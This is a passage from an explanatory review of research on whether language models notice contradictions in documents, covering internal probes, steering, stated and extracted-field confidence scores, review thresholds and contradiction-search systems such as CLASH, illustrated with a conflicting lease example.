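The other five models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama-3.1-70B and two sizes of GPT-OSS. Claude did best on inferential conflicts, but scored only 44.3%.

These scores don't measure how well models detect contradictions. By Yang and colleagues' definitions, the passages in temporal, granularity and ambiguity conflicts, which make up 52% of the cases, are compatible with one another. Some inferential conflicts are doubtful too. One published example asks whether Miroslav Venhoda, a Czech choral conductor, loved music. The passages say that all choral conductors are musicians and that some musicians love music, and add weak hints in both directions. The right answer is "uncertain" only because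 the passages leave the question open.

To test whether models register conflicts internally, Yang and colleagues paired each conflicting case with a consistent version and trained probes on the models' internal states to tell the two apart. In the middle and later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes reached AUCs above 0.85 for most types of conflict, and GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. Temporal and ambiguity conflicts became detectable in early layers, and inferential conflicts and misinformation in later ones. Llama still got only about a quarter of the inferential questions right. Yang and colleagues interpret these results as awareness of conflict that the models fail to act on.

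The probes may have detected something simpler, because Yang and colleagues made the consistent versions mainly by removing passages. For misinformation, they kept only the true ones. In one published example, this would reduce three passages to one, so a probe could succeed just by measuring length. It could also detect GPT-5's writing style, since GPT-5 wrote many of the false passages they removed.

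Length can't easily explain all the results, however. Yang and colleagues also removed articles from a set of news stories from the website AllSides, which differ in emphasis and framing without directly contradicting each other, but the probes did little better than chance there. They did much better on a dataset of openly opposing statements. They also did better when two chains of reasoning reached plainly incompatible conclusions than when the conflict took several steps to work out. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models depend heavily on surface signals. The probes probably detect a mixture of explicit disagreement and differences in how the researchers constructed the texts.

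A fairer test would replace the conflicting passage with a consistent one of the same length and style. The edit to clause 19 suggested earlier, which makes the sixty days bind the landlord, would also work for testing probes.

### The pull of the first passage

Yang and colleagues also tested why models make poor use of conflicting passages. In Llama-3.1-8B's summaries, the first passage accounted for 38% of the measured contribution in granularity conflicts and 35% in perspective conflicts, compared with about 19% and 22% if the model had used all the passages equally. The first passage still dominated after they shuffled the order, so its position mattered, not just its content. The model's internal state showed the same bias. After the model read all the passages, its state was closest to the one it had after reading only the first.

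They tried to correct this by steering. For a sample of cases, they recorded the model's internal state after it read each passage alone and averaged these states to get a neutral centre, μ. They then recorded its state after it read all the passages together, *c*. The steering direction was

*u* = (μ − *c*) / |μ − *c*|,

after averaging μ and *c* over the sample. Adding *u* to the model's state at every step pushes it away from the first passage and towards equal use of them all. For comparison, they also tried an existing method that makes a model rely more on the supplied text as a whole.

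| Accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B | Without steering | Steered to rely more on the text | Steered towards equal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential | 24.8% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Misinformation | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Temporal | 19.5% | 34.7% | 38.7% |

Llama's summaries also became more balanced. GPT-OSS-20B improved by 10 points on inferential conflicts but by less than one on temporal conflicts, and its summaries of granularity conflicts became slightly less balanced. The comparison method produced between half and four-fifths of Llama's gains in accuracy, so much of the improvement may have come from increased attention to the text in general.

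This is still good evidence that the way a model combines passages internally affects its answers. But the steering changed the balance between passages, not the signal the probes found. To show that models use an internal signal of conflict, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken that signal and see whether the models' warnings changed.

### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues ran this kind of test on stated confidence to find out whether a model works out its confidence when asked or forms it earlier and retrieves it. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. Information in the network flows only from earlier text to later text, so the state at the line break can't reflect the request.

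Steering the model at the line break raised or lowered the confidence rating it later gave, but the same change one token later had no effect. Copying the state at the line break from low-confidence questions to high-confidence ones also lowered the model's ratings, although the questions and answers stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence question didn't have this effect, so the state at the line break seems to hold confidence and not just the content of the answer.

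Kumaran and colleagues then cut the links between the position where the model produces its rating and earlier parts of the text. With a short prompt, cutting the links to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than cutting links to an unimportant token. Cutting the links to the line break changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to form its confidence just after answering and retrieve it when asked for a rating, although they allow that other routes contribute. They found the same general pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

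The stored confidence reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. But this assessment wasn't more accurate, since stated confidence had an AUC of 0.71 and the average token probability had 0.75.

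The main experiments used trivia questions and didn't let Gemma reason in writing before rating its confidence. If the same mechanism operates when a model reads a lease, asking "how sure are you?" after it answers "thirty days" would mostly retrieve an assessment it had already made, and wouldn't send it back to look for clause 19. A tenant would do better to ask it to find every clause about notice and compare them.

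### Whether internal signals are better, and who can use them

A model's internal signals can be a better measure of confidence than what it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes reached AUCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on items where stated confidence was near chance, and attributes the difference to a failure to pass the internal signal on to the output. Even with an AUC of 0.8, a user would have to discard many correct answers to remove most of the errors. Also, a probe trained on a model's right and wrong answers predicts accuracy but does not show how the model read the text.

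The case for internal signals is weaker for conflict. ContextConflict's probes found differences that the models' answers didn't reflect, but researchers haven't yet shown that those differences represent conflict or that the models use them. A correct explanation of how clauses 4 and 19 disagree is better evidence that a model has compared them than a high probe score, because a probe can't identify the clauses or how they disagree. An internal signal would be most useful when the model's answer doesn't mention a conflict, since it would be a reason to have the model check again.

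Using such a signal requires access to the model's internal states. Anyone with suitable hardware can read them in open models such as Llama, Gemma and GPT-OSS, but normally only the developer can read them in closed models such as GPT-5. A firm that reviews leases could run an open model with a probe, but it would need labelled leases to train the probe and would have to retrain it after changing models. A tenant using a chatbot sees only the model's answers, unless the developer builds in a probe and shows its warnings.

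## Confidence scores on claims extracted from real documents

Businesses and government offices already use confidence scores to decide which parts of a model's reading a person should check. A program splits a document into claims, such as "the tenant may leave on thirty days' notice", or fills in a fixed list of fields, such as "notice period: 30 days". It then scores each one, accepts those above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. These organizations hope that people will have much less to check and that few errors will get through.

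### Three questions behind one score

A score of 0.95 next to "notice period: 30 days" could express confidence in any of three claims about a lease. The first is that the lease states thirty days. The second is that the model read this in the right sense, as notice from the tenant and not from the landlord, with nothing elsewhere in the lease that changes it. The third is that the tenant can leave after thirty days, which also depends on later amendments and on the law. A model can copy the clause perfectly and still be wrong about the second and third claims.

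Lonkar separates the first two questions by storing three versions of each financial fact: the characters on the page, such as "1.250,00 EUR"; the standardized amount, 1,250 euros; and the fact's role, such as debit or credit.

*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) scored each extracted value separately from the evidence for it, because either can be right when the other is wrong. Gemini 3 Flash extracted the values, and a small open model marked where each one appeared on the page. On 8,854 fields where the small model marked the wrong place, the value score still had an AUC of 0.918. A high value score therefore doesn't mean that the highlighted passage supports the value, and the tenant could get the right notice period with a link to the wrong clause.

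None of these scores covers the third question. A model that accurately reports a false statement has read the document well, so checking whether the statement is true requires other sources.

### How claims are split, and what gets lost

The fields on an invoice are known in advance, but someone has to decide what counts as a claim in a lease or a report. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research system that uses a language model to extract claims from text one sentence at a time. It first removes anything nobody could verify, such as opinions and advice. Next it looks for ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", the meaning of "they", "the policy" and "next year" may be unclear. Grammar can also be ambiguous. A sentence about AI advancing renewable energy and sustainable agriculture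 at two companies could mean that AI advanced both at each company, or one at each.

Claimify resolves an ambiguity only if the question and the surrounding sentences would lead most readers to the same interpretation. Otherwise it labels the whole sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it. This happened to between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the language model. Claimify turns the remaining sentences into short claims that should make sense on their own.

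This amounts to a confidence threshold for the second question, whether the model read the text in the right sense. Claimify applies it before anyone scores the claim. But the model itself judges whether the text is ambiguous, and Metropolitansky and Larson didn't measure how accurate those judgments are.

In a test on 396 answers written by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, about 99% of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the text, but together they covered only 87.6% of the verifiable information. A claim that the system doesn't extract gets no score, so no threshold can flag it. Systems that extract fixed fields also omit information. In *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages to 27.9% on those of more than fifty, and that commercial models often cut long lists short. Their company sells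 a competing product, which came first in the test, but the finding about shortened lists is easy to verify.

A claim can also lose context it needs. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, the source sentence describes John Smith supporting government regulations in a podcast episode on electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" follows from that sentence, but a fact-checker who finds that he opposes healthcare regulation might mark it false. For about 19% of Claimify's claims, adding the missing context changed either the verdict or the evidence that could justify it. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims from a different system, in which only one misstated the source but 13 couldn't be interpreted alone.

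Splitting too little causes other errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes models that marked a claim with several parts as supported when the evidence covered only some of them. "The tenant may leave on thirty days' notice and must return all keys" could be marked as supported by evidence that mentions only the keys. There is no natural place to stop splitting, since even "California has banned plastic bags" contains the claim that California exists. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the number of claims changes the overall score. A summary with one correct claim and one wrong claim scores 50% for accuracy, but splitting the correct claim into three raises the score to 75%.

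Claimify's sentence-by-sentence approach is a particular weakness for the lease, because it would read clauses 4 and 19 each with only a few neighbouring sentences as context. It could extract thirty days from one and sixty from the other, and both claims would be faithful and unambiguous. Listing them together would make the conflict easier to spot, but neither claim's score would reveal it.

Models also struggled to connect distant parts of a document in *Can AI Validate Science?* by Javaji, Cao and colleagues (2025). PhD students marked claims and the evidence for them in 100 AI papers, and six models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to find both. The RAND benchmark, by contrast, supplied the claims. The best F1 was 0.59 for claims and 0.47 for evidence, where F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Some models linked claims to passages that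 sounded relevant but didn't support them. Others missed evidence far from the claim, such as a table of results that supported a sentence in the introduction.

The scoring probably understated the models' precision. The students marked only about three claims per paper, so a model lost credit for finding a genuine claim they hadn't marked. The evidence that the models missed is a clearer sign of poor reading, though all six models are now old.

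### ExtractConf: scoring the fields on an invoice

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) compared ways to assign confidence scores to fields that GPT-4o had extracted from real invoices. GPT-4o got about 71 of the 267 test fields wrong (26.6%). Kumar's system, ExtractConf, combines 40 measurements of the model's output and of the page. Kumar trained it on another 1,072 fields with known answers, and also trained versions that used only some of the measurements.

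| Score | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Trained on token probabilities only | 0.880 | 0.180 |
| Trained on text recognition only | 0.896 | 0.197 |
| ExtractConf without its second reading | 0.911 | 0.184 |
| ExtractConf | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| ExtractConf, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.034 |

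Choosing a score by its ECE would mean picking five-sample agreement (0.075) over ExtractConf (0.199), although agreement is much worse at separating errors from correct values. Calibration is also easier to fix than ranking. Kumar adjusted ExtractConf's scores to match the accuracy seen on other fields, which cut the ECE to 0.034 and barely changed the AUC. A similar adjustment would not make five-sample agreement much better at ranking, because agreement can take only a few values, so many right and wrong fields get the same score.

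ExtractConf has GPT-4o read each invoice twice, with differently structured prompts. With the first, called Hunter, GPT-4o must give a value for every field on a list, so it tends to invent values for fields that are missing or unclear. With the second, called Mapper, it gives the most noticeable values in the document as a whole. It then invents less but tends to miss values that don't stand out.

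The two readings tend to go wrong in different ways, so they are less likely to share an error than two answers to the same prompt. If Hunter returns a due date and Mapper doesn't mention one, the date may be invented. If they return different dates, the invoice may contain both. On the lease, Hunter might return only thirty days when asked for the notice period, while Mapper might list both periods. But one model does both readings, so a misconception could affect both.

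Adding the Mapper reading raised the AUC from 0.911 to 0.928, but the test had only about 71 errors, so the gain could be chance. The error rate among accepted fields, averaged over all possible thresholds, fell by about a third, which is better evidence that the second reading helps.

Most of the gap between 0.705 and 0.928 comes from training, so it overstates the value of the extra signals. A classifier using only token probabilities and their spread already reached 0.880. Kumar also reports 99.1% accuracy when ExtractConf accepts the top 80% of fields, which is impossible for this test. The top 80% would be about 214 fields, and only 196 in the whole test were correct, so accuracy could not exceed 92%. The figure may belong to a smaller group of fields with the highest scores.

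The text-recognition result bears most on comprehension. A separate program converted the image of each invoice into text and rated how legible each word was. A classifier that used only this program's output did slightly better than the one that used GPT-4o's token probabilities (0.896 against 0.880). Kumar's conclusion that the document, not the model, causes the errors is too strong, because the difference is small for a sample of 267 fields. The text-recognition signals also include whether the extracted value appears anywhere on the page, which can reveal that the model invented a value as well as that it misread a blurred one.

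Still, if legibility predicts errors this well, many of those errors probably come from misrecognized characters rather than misunderstood content. A score based on legibility mostly addresses the first question, whether the claim appears in the document. The word "thirty" in clause 4 is clearly printed and easy to find, so it would score well regardless of what clause 19 contained.

Newer models don't always give better signals. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on invoices and order forms for OCBC, a Singapore bank. Stated confidence and agreement across five samples had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.74. A trained score that also used legibility, the value's position on the page and checks such as whether the amounts add up reached at least 0.91. With errors limited to 10%, the models' own signals could be used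 to automatically approve at most 7% of fields, compared with 49% to 72% for the combined score.

Stated confidence did much better in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026). On receipts, stated confidence had an AUC of 0.845 for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 0.610 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A firm therefore can't assume that a score that works for one model will work for another.

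### What a threshold does

In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read handwritten pages from land registers in Bangladesh. The confidence score for each field is the lowest probability the model gave to any token in it. If every field on a page scores at least 0.99, a person quickly checks the values against the scan and confirms them with one keypress. All other pages get a full field-by-field review.

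| Threshold of 0.99 | Quick check | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 2,702 | about 2,400 |
| Pages with an error | 19 | about 660 |
| Share with an error | 0.7% | about 27% |

The threshold catches 97.2% of the pages with errors (recall), and about 27% of the pages it flags have errors (precision). Munim and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.965. Their percentages imply that about 890 more pages would skip the full review and nearly 30 more pages with errors would get only a quick check. One wrong digit in these documents can attach land to the wrong record, so this is a worse trade here than it might be for a library catalogue.

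Token probability worked far better on these pages than on Kumar's invoices, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97 for the lowest token probability in a field. This may be because the model had trained on about 41,000 similar pages and most of its errors were misread digits. When two digits look alike, the model can split its probability between them. Using the lowest probability instead of the average explains little of the difference, since the average did nearly as well for whole pages.

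The confidence score also contributed less to the speedup than having a draft to correct. Compared with typing, operators were 2.9 times faster even on pages sent to full review, and 3.3 times faster on pages sent to a quick check.

Where to set the threshold depends on what an error costs. Lonkar compares two expected losses. If a field has probability *q* of being correct and an error costs *L*, accepting it has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L*. Reviewing it costs *c*, and the reviewer leaves an error with probability *r*, for an expected loss of *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore better when

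*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

Suppose a lawyer charges £20 to check a field and leaves 2% of checked fields wrong. If a mistake about the notice period would cost the tenant £1,000, the lawyer should check that field whenever its confidence score is below 1 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.96. For the landlord's phone number, where a mistake might cost £50, the threshold is 1 − 0.02 − 0.40 = 0.58. A single threshold for the whole lease would be wrong for at least one of these fields. The rule also needs calibrated scores, because it uses *q* as a probability. Ranking the fields by score is enough to decide which to check first.

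A threshold that works on past documents may fail on new ones. In 5 of the 15 villages that Munim and colleagues tested, fewer than 99% of the pages sent to a quick check were fully correct. Gurram repeatedly chose a threshold on half of a set of 800 receipts and tested it on the other half, aiming to keep the error rate among accepted fields to 10%. On average, the thresholds accepted 32% of fields with an error rate of 9.6%, but the rate exceeded 10% in 19 of 40 attempts.

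One reason is that errors cluster. If a receipt is hard to read, several of its fields go wrong together, so 1,000 fields provide only about as much evidence as 500 independent ones. A stricter method that treated each receipt as a single observation accepted 6% of fields. But the true error rate was probably lower than these figures. Three people checked 149 of the accepted fields and found only two errors. The difference arose partly because the automatic scoring had marked some correct values as wrong.

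If a firm checks 100 independent fields and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, according to a formula Lonkar gives.

Scores also become less useful on unfamiliar kinds of document. Harikrishnan and colleagues trained one version of their value score mainly on a model's internal states. Its AUC was 0.914 on the kinds of document it had trained on, but 0.795 on one new kind of form and 0.543, barely above chance, on another. Retraining with about 120 labelled fields from one new set of forms raised the AUC of their evidence score from 0.641 to 0.905. A firm that starts using a system on leases should therefore expect to label some leases first.

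### What commercial scores mean

Companies that sell document extraction attach different meanings to similar numbers. Box, a cloud storage company, describes its score as an estimate of how likely a value is to be correct. Box's *Metadata confidence level* suggests accepting values that score 0.90 or more, verifying those from 0.70 to 0.89 and reviewing the rest. LandingAI's score is only a ranking. In *Introducing Confidence Scores*, Ragsdale writes that it "is not a probability of correctness" and recommends a starting threshold of 0.95. At the suggested thresholds, a value that scores 0.92 would be accepted at Box, but a passage with the same score would count as uncertain at LandingAI.

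The scores also measure different things. LandingAI's score measures the model's confidence in what it identified in a region of the page, such as a line of text or a table cell. It could be high for both clause 4 and clause 19, because both are easy to read. Box scores the extracted value, which is closer to the second question. Its documentation gives the example of an invoice field named "company_name". It may be unclear whether the customer wants the seller or the buyer, and this may lower the score. A more specific field description can fix that. Someone extracting terms from a lease would do better to ask for "every notice period that applies to the tenant, with its clause number" than for "notice period", which allows only one answer.

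Box tells customers to "validate the critical data regardless of the confidence score". For the tenant, that means checking the notice period even if it scores 0.99. Box also advises tracking how often high-scoring values are correct, which would show a firm whether values scored 0.90 are right 90% of the time on its own documents.

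## Searching real document collections for contradictions

None of the scores on extracted fields compares one clause with another, so an organization that wants to find conflicts between its documents has to search for them separately. As with the pairs of clauses in a single lease, false flags can easily outnumber correct ones. A collection of 1,755 clauses has

1,755 × 1,754 / 2 = 1,539,135 pairs.

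Suppose 100 of these truly conflict, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest. It produces 90 correct flags and about 1,539 false ones, so its precision is

90 / (90 + 1,539) ≈ 5.5%.

Someone would have to read 18 flags for every real conflict. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one pair in 17,000.

### How CLASH narrows the search

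The 1,755 clauses come from the real personnel policies of a local government. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) used these policies in *CLASH* to test a search system of the same name.

CLASH first has a language model add a sentence of context to each clause. "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about leave, overtime or purchasing, so the model reads a summary of the document and the neighbouring clauses, then writes that this clause concerns vacation leave. In a set of employment regulations from the University of South Florida, the added context raised the share of known conflicts with a correct clause among the top 20 search results from 74% to 98%. On the local government's policies, the share rose only from 80% to 81%.

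The system then looks for clauses on similar subjects. Similarity alone can miss a conflict, so a language model also invents a clause that would contradict the one being checked. For a clause *c*, an invented clause *h* and a candidate *x*,

score(*x*) = ½ sim(*c*, *x*) + ½ sim(*h*, *x*),

where sim measures how similar two clauses' vectors are. For clause 4 of the lease, the invented clause might be "The tenant must give sixty days' notice before leaving." Suppose clause 19, under its heading about keys, has a similarity of 0.50 to clause 4 but 0.80 to the invented clause. It scores 0.65. A clause about the landlord's notice before repairs, with similarities of 0.65 and 0.55, scores 0.60. Clause 19 comes out ahead, whereas a filter based on similarity to clause 4 alone, like the one in LegalWiz, would have preferred the clause about repairs.

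Keeping 25 candidates per clause leaves about 31,000 pairs, or 2% of the total. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 31 false flags, but these are the most similar pairs, so a detector will make more mistakes on them than on random pairs.

Next, a small model (GPT-5 mini) screens the pairs and keeps any that might conflict. On the local government's policies, it kept 490 pairs, including 92 of the 100 known conflicts. A stronger model then judges each remaining pair, along with the five clauses before and after each clause, because policies often put a rule in one clause and its exception in the next. Adding this surrounding text cut GPT-5.1's false alarms from 29 to 5, but also reduced the number of conflicts it found from 81 to 76.

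### What the scores and discoveries are worth

Sami and colleagues compared CLASH with a sentence-pair classifier and with a model that was given a whole document and asked to find the contradictions in it. The table shows each method's F1 score.

| Method | Local government policies | University regulations | Confidentiality agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASH, with its best model | 0.840 | 0.869 | 0.921 |
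| Sentence-pair classifier | 0.611 | 0.469 | 0.335 |
| Whole document in one prompt | 0.20 to 0.23 | 0.20 to 0.23 | – |

On the two policy collections, the classifier scored above 0.340, the maximum the abstract gives for the alternatives, but it was judging pairs that CLASH had already selected, so it wasn't a fully separate method. Whole-document prompting did as badly as the abstract suggests. It found over 90% of the conflicts within single documents, but at least 86% of its flags were wrong. That comparison used only Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick, so GPT-5.1 might have done better.

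CLASH's high scores on policies were measured on planted conflicts. Sami and colleagues took real clauses and wrote others that contradicted them, for example by reversing an obligation, changing a number or moving a deadline. CLASH's invented clauses are made in much the same way, so the test probably overstates how well the system works. The confidentiality agreements were labelled by human annotators, but conflicts were not rare in them because the researchers chose the agreements with the most contradictions and compared their clauses with 12 fixed statements.

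The scoring is also lenient. It doesn't count a false alarm if one of the two clauses belongs to a planted conflict, a rule that excused 184 of the 490 pairs that passed the screening. The large number of planted conflicts raises precision too. If the local government's policies had contained three conflicts instead of 100, the same recall and the same five false alarms would have given a precision of about 31% rather than 94%.

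The search for conflicts that nobody had planted is therefore more informative. Four language models voted on the leftover flags, and the researchers checked the survivors against the source documents. They confirmed none in the local government's policies and three in the university's. They also ran CLASH on 27 volumes of US Defense Department policy on civilian staff, where they confirmed two of 30 candidates. The five were:

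- Two university policies name different forms for reporting discrimination.
- One university regulation says that staff without permanent status can't file a grievance over their dismissal, while another lets them file one if the university has wrongly applied a regulation.
- The university's pay regulation bars employees from any raise unless they are in pay status, but promises people returning from unpaid leave the mandatory raises they missed.
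- Two Defense Department volumes require different performance ratings for a bonus.
- One volume ranks people on a reemployment list above military spouses in hiring, while another requires managers to pick a military spouse who is among the best qualified.

Sami and colleagues define a contradiction as two clauses that, in some situation, both apply but can't both be satisfied. The hiring rules fit this best, because a manager with one applicant of each kind can't follow both volumes. The pay regulation is more doubtful, since the university could grant the missed raises once the employee is back in pay status. The bonus rules conflict only if both volumes cover the same employees, and the two form names might refer to the same form. All five deserve an editor's attention, but some may differ only in wording.

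### Defining a contradiction and demanding proof

People are more likely to ask a chatbot directly than to build a system like CLASH. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, tested the direct approach on the privacy policies of ten popular apps. They used one prompt that only asked for contradictions and another that also defined them, mainly as cases where a policy denies collecting or sharing a broad kind of data, such as personal information, but elsewhere admits it for a specific kind, such as email addresses. Two of the researchers checked every flagged contradiction.

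| Model and prompt | Flags | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, simple | 44 | 4 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.2, with a definition | 19 | 5 | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple | 35 | 6 | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a definition | 28 | 7 | 25.0% |

The definition helped mostly by removing false flags, since each model found only one more real contradiction with it. One of the removed flags concerned WhatsApp's policy, which names WhatsApp Ireland as the service provider for users in the EU but tells users to send privacy questions to WhatsApp LLC in the United States. These statements don't conflict, because one company can provide a service while another answers questions about privacy. Aryal and colleagues suggest that the model had reacted to the different names.

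Even the flags the researchers accepted can be debatable. In its policy, TikTok denies sharing personal information for advertising based on people's activity across different services, but elsewhere it says that it shares information with business partners for purposes that include advertising. The researchers counted this as a contradiction because the second statement might cover advertising based on activity across services, but it might refer only to other kinds.

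These precision figures are based on very few cases. One more correct flag would have raised GPT-5.2's precision from 26.3% to 32%, and rearranging the same instructions lowered it to 20.8%. The models found 18 different contradictions, but 15 of them turned up with only one combination of model and prompt, and no combination found more than seven. A single search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a policy is consistent.

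Requiring a model to prove each conflict seems to help more than defining what counts as one. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched the OpenAI Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave. They extracted 405 rules and grouped related ones of equal authority, because the document already settles conflicts between rules of different authority. When they asked Claude Opus 5 to list inconsistencies within each group, it reported 221, of which three (1.4%) were real.

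They then required every report to include a concrete situation in which both rules apply, an explanation of why no response could obey both, and an argument that nothing in the surrounding text resolves the problem. Of the 13 inconsistencies the model now reported, five were real (38.5%). In one of these five, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for automatic processing. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out the false premise.

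When given the whole document at once, the model reported 9 contradictions in one version of the test and 16 in another, none of them valid. Often it had identified tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception. In one case, a passage permitted the model to transform user-supplied text, and other passages prohibited certain content. The model reported a conflict, although the first passage explicitly applied the permission to such content.

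### Conflicts that get lost in prose

Two statements can conflict only if they are about the same thing, and ordinary prose doesn't always make it obvious whether they are. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) tested this in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* by presenting the same contradictory evidence in different forms.

Suppose laboratories A, B and C repeat some of one another's experiments, but a copying accident may have reversed every result in a laboratory's records, so that increases appear as decreases. If A and B report the same direction for a shared experiment, the accident reversed both records or neither. B and C also agree on a shared experiment, but A and C disagree on another. Writing *x* = 1 for reversed records and *x* = 0 for intact ones gives

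*x*_A = *x*_B,  *x*_B = *x*_C,  *x*_A ≠ *x*_C.

The constraints can't all be true, so a reader can at best find the answer that satisfies the most of them. The test cases had 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. The best answer satisfied 23 constraints, the second-best satisfied 22, and no other satisfied more than 21.

Zeevi and colleagues gave models the constraints directly and also as 44 short laboratory reports that didn't identify which two described the same experiment. In one version of the reports, the rival answer fitted expected biology better. The table shows how often each model found the best-supported answer in 48 cases.

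| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The constraints themselves | 90% | 96% |
| Reports in which biology favours neither answer | 77% | 79% |
| Reports in which biology favours the rival | 65% | 27% |
| The same reports, with a request to restate them formally | 88% | 44% |
| The same again, with a sentence saying that two laboratories ran each experiment | 85% | 92% |

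When biology favoured the rival, Claude wrongly chose it in 34 of the 48 cases. One added sentence about how the experiments were designed corrected most of these errors, even though it didn't specify which reports belonged together. Claude could therefore clearly handle the logic, and its difficulty seems to have been in working out what to compare. The added sentence didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model did much better when asked to restate the evidence formally.

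Every prompt included a statement that the evidence conflicted, so the result doesn't show that models fail to notice contradictions. The reports were artificial, and the "expected biology" came from GPT-5.6 Sol, not from biologists. Letting background knowledge outweigh a single constraint isn't always wrong, as Zeevi and colleagues acknowledge.

A test on real papers also suggests that finding the right passages is a large part of the problem. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 detected 12 of 13 known contradictions in cancer research papers when given only the relevant passages, considerably more than with the full papers. However, choosing the passages gave the model a strong hint about where to look.

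For the lease, this suggests restating every clause about notice in one format that states who gives it, to whom, how long it is and what it is for. Clauses 4 and 19 would then look like answers to the same question, despite the heading about keys. But the restatement could drop an exception, or turn "may" into "must", and so create a conflict that isn't in the lease. Xie and colleagues kept their rules in ordinary language for this reason.

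### When a flag reflects more than wording

Many apparent contradictions disappear once a reader knows the circumstances. *BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two claims about a cut-off for deciding whether the antibiotic colistin will work against a bacterium. One claim is that the cut-off correctly identifies susceptible samples in Greek intensive care units, and the other is that it misclassifies 30% of resistant samples in Thailand. Both can be true because the strains and laboratory methods differ.

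A detector that ignores such context will flag harmless differences. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, ran their system on 700 facts from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44 as inconsistent, and people confirmed 23 of those. Its typical mistakes included treating a rounded number as a conflict with the exact one and treating a Japanese album title, "DoriMusu 1", as a conflict with its English version, "Dreams 1".

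The university regulations in the CLASH tests provide better evidence that models can take scope into account. The university has parallel rules for faculty and staff, which can't contradict each other because they never apply to the same person. The permissive screening didn't filter out pairs of one faculty rule and one staff rule, which made up 15.4% of the candidates before it and 19.8% after. But when the final models read each pair with its surrounding text, almost none of their false alarms were pairs of this kind.

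The same skill can lead a model to explain away a real conflict. GPT-5.1 rejected 16 of the planted conflicts that reached it from the local government's policies, in most cases because it decided that the two clauses covered different situations. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found this tendency in eight models that read small sets of research abstracts. On average, the models attributed 35% of the real conflicts to differences in study conditions that didn't explain them. The two most accurate models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, ran with little or no reasoning, so they may do better with more.

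A flag is therefore good evidence of comprehension only if the model can also identify whom the conflict affects and explain why no exception resolves it. A model that looks only for rules nobody can obey together might dismiss the conflict in the lease, because a tenant who gives sixty days' notice complies with both clauses. The clauses conflict when a tenant gives thirty days' notice, because clause 4 lets her leave and clause 19 doesn't.

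Making the sixty days bind the landlord is one small edit that can test whether the model has grasped this, and others can too. If clause 19 required "two months" instead of "sixty days", the flag should remain. If clause 19 began "Where clause 4 does not apply", the flag should disappear, although the text would still contain both "thirty" and "sixty".
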